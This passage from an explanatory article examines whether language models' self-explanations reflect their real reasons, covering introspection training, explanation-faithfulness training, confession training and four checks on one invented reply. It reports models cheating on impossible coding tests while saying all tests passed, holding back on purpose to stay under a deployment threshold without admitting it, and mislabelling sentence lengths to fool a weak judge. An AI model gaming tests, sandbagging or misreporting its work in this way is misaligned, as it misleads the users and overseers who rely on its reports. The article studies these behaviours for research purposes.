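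Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that accurate self-reports can appear without training on reports. They repeated Plunkett and colleagues' training on invented characters' choices with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which learned to act on the preferences it was taught well before it could describe them. At an early point in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with those preferences, but its reports of how it weighed each attribute correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Much later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

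The researchers then built 32 models on the early version and 32 on the late one, and measured which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers suspect that the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the model's existing ability to describe things could access them. But all the accurate models came from the late version, so some of the difference could be due to longer training rather than accuracy.

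Both studies support a well-grounded form of reconstruction. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the model can see the whole question when it explains its answer, so it can work the answer out again. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, the model reports in a fresh conversation. Neither experiment requires anything from a finished run.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection (2026)* comes closer to testing whether training can give a model access to its internal states. Eight open models without special training did no better than guessing when reporting whether researchers had tampered with their activations, although simple probes could detect the tampering in the same activations. A model trained for the task detected tampering almost perfectly, including kinds it had not seen in training. So training can connect a model's reports to its internal states, at least for reports of whether someone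 has tampered with them.

### Rewarding explanations that draw on the same words

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to do better on a measure much like Parcalabescu and Frank's. A model answers a multiple-choice question and writes five explanations of its answer. Software then hides different sets of words in the question, 500 times, to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer and to each explanation.

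The researchers compare the order of the contributions and ignore their sizes:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [m(m² − 1)]

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. In a simplified apartment example with four items, suppose the answer depended most on the key desk, followed by the arrival time, the price and the view. An explanation that relied most on the desk, then the price, the time and the view, would score 0.8. One that relied most on the price, then the view, the desk and the time, would score −0.6. Training makes the best-scoring of the five explanations more likely relative to the worst.

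The improvement was small. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on commonsense questions, the average score rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Training the model to imitate only the best explanations, without the worst ones for contrast, lowered the score to 0.107. Three people rated 80 explanations and found those from the trained models about as plausible as the others (2.88 and 2.92 out of 3), so a reader would be unlikely to notice whether an explanation had improved on this score.

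Most of this gain came from the explanations, since the score still reached 0.202 when the original model answered and the trained model explained. Cosine similarity, which also reflects the sizes of the contributions, barely changed in that setup but rose by about a fifth when the trained model also gave the answers. Some of the agreement therefore seems to have come from a change in how the model answered.

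A more serious difficulty is deciding which words mattered. Training on one method of estimating contributions did little to improve scores on another. The two main methods picked the same best explanation out of five only about 20 percent of the time, which is how often two unrelated methods would agree by chance. Admoni and colleagues describe this result as part of a "moderate" agreement.

The score also depends on which words influenced the writing of an explanation, regardless of the reason the explanation gives. A model could draw heavily on "10 p.m." while writing that the station is cheaper. At best, this training makes explanations depend on the same parts of the question as the answer does, without directly rewarding the model for giving the right reason.

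### Confessions

OpenAI trains models to give a different kind of account, a report on whether an answer did what it should have. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues describe asking for this report after the model has answered. The model lists the objectives that a good answer had to meet, argues whether the answer met each one, and then lists any uncertainties and judgment calls.

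A judge rewards this confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore admit it and keep the reward it got by cheating. The researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in.

Barak and colleagues argue that a model will usually find it easier to be honest with the second judge than to fool it, though it might learn to fool that judge as well. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 percent chance of getting away with a trick, so the trick is more likely to be rewarded. Once it has used the trick, it can point to the exact lines, which a judge can easily check. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing is more likely to be rewarded than a lie that works half the time.

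They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a chef's letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of them.

On other tests, training generally made models more likely to admit plainly that a fault had made them miss an objective, where before they had often said they were unsure. The exception was a test in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. There, full admissions became less common after training. When the model fell short of a full admission, it usually admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was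 trying to stay under the limit.

Admitting a fault is different from explaining a decision. A fault is a mismatch between an answer and a standard, and a careful reader can often find it by comparing the two. "I recommended an apartment without mentioning the other one's key desk" is a correct admission, but anyone could make it after reading the conversation, and it does not explain why the model left out the desk or chose the station.

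Barak and colleagues report that models confess less often to faults that come from confusion than to faults they committed knowingly. A model may also answer the form's questions honestly but leave out problems the form doesn't ask about. Monitors that read confessions were often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias than monitors that read the reasoning trace.

Some models' ordinary reports could be much more informative. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 of 360 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those. A report that all tests passed was true, but it omitted how the model had made them pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and told the user about the bad test in 238.

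A model can also confess to faults it doesn't have. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model in which researchers had planted no hidden fault. It still confessed to specific bad goals when questioned directly, mostly maximizing engagement and collecting data, and the details followed the wording of the question. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, models mostly avoided claiming faults that had not occurred.

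Confession training might teach a model to use information from its original run, since Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model can still access the activations from that run. But they had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. Without that comparison, the improvement could come from the model reading the answer more thoroughly.

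### Four checks on one reply

A person with only a finished explanation can't retrain the model, but can still test what it wrote. Suppose the traveler uses an app built on an open model, and the app's developer wants to check the reply that the station apartment is $20 a night cheaper. The app saved the model's notes in a log but deleted them from the conversation before the traveler asked why. (All the results below are invented.)

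The developer first checks the log, where the notes mention only the key desk, so the reply does not restate them. The model already had no direct access to the notes, because they had been deleted from the conversation. Had they still been there, the mismatch would have shown only that this reply was not repeating them. A match would have ruled out little, since the traveler's message mentions both the price and the key desk, unless it involved a detail the model could hardly have come up with again, such as the name of a neighbor it had invented in the notes. If the reply repeated that name, both rationalization and reconstruction would be very unlikely.

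Next, the developer gives a model from another family the same message and recommendation, and asks why the first model chose the station. Over 100 tries, the second model cites price 65 times, while the first cites it 70 times. This check can't rule out any of the three readings by itself, because a shared stock explanation or similar habits could account for the agreement. The comparison would count against rationalization only if the first model's reasons predicted its choices better than the second model's reasons did.

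The third check is to change the cited factor. The developer runs the original question 100 times in new conversations, then changes the prices and asks again. Changing the main competing factor as well helps, because a recommendation that never changes can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

| Version of the question | Station recommended |
|---|---|
| Original | 100 of 100 |
| Both apartments cost $100 | 99 of 100 |
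| Harbor apartment costs $60 | 97 of 100 |
| Key desk open until midnight, original prices | 40 of 100 |
| Key desk open until midnight, both cost $100 | 15 of 100 |

Price makes almost no difference when the desk closes at 10, but when the desk stays open until midnight, making the prices equal cuts recommendations of the station from 40 to 15. Price can therefore affect the model's recommendation, although it did not decide this one. The result rules out an accurate reconstruction of why the model recommended the station, but not a failed attempt at one. If the notes had been available, the result would not rule out direct access, because a model can faithfully repeat a mistaken trace. Even if the test had shown that price mattered here, the explanation could still have been a rationalization, because the obvious reason is sometimes the true one.

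For the last check, the developer attributes a different answer to the model. In a new conversation with the same question and no notes, they prefill the model's turn with "Book the apartment by the harbor" and ask why it said that. In 72 of 100 tries, the model praises the view. In the other 28, it calls the recommendation a mistake because the traveler could not collect the keys.

The model never recommended the harbor in 100 tries at the original question, so if it reconsidered the choice each time it gave an explanation, it should nearly always have objected. Its 72 defenses of the harbor are evidence that it doesn't usually explain by reconstruction, although some may be politeness, which is a problem in swap tests generally. Objecting every time would have been evidence against rationalization. Neither result could establish direct access to the original reasoning, because the developer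 wrote the recommendation and there was no original run.

The reply about price is best read as a rationalization, because the deletion had ruled out the notes as its source and a model that had reconsidered the choice would probably have mentioned the key desk again. The third check's result is still useful to the traveler. If the harbor's desk extends its hours, asking for a new recommendation is worthwhile even if neither price has changed.
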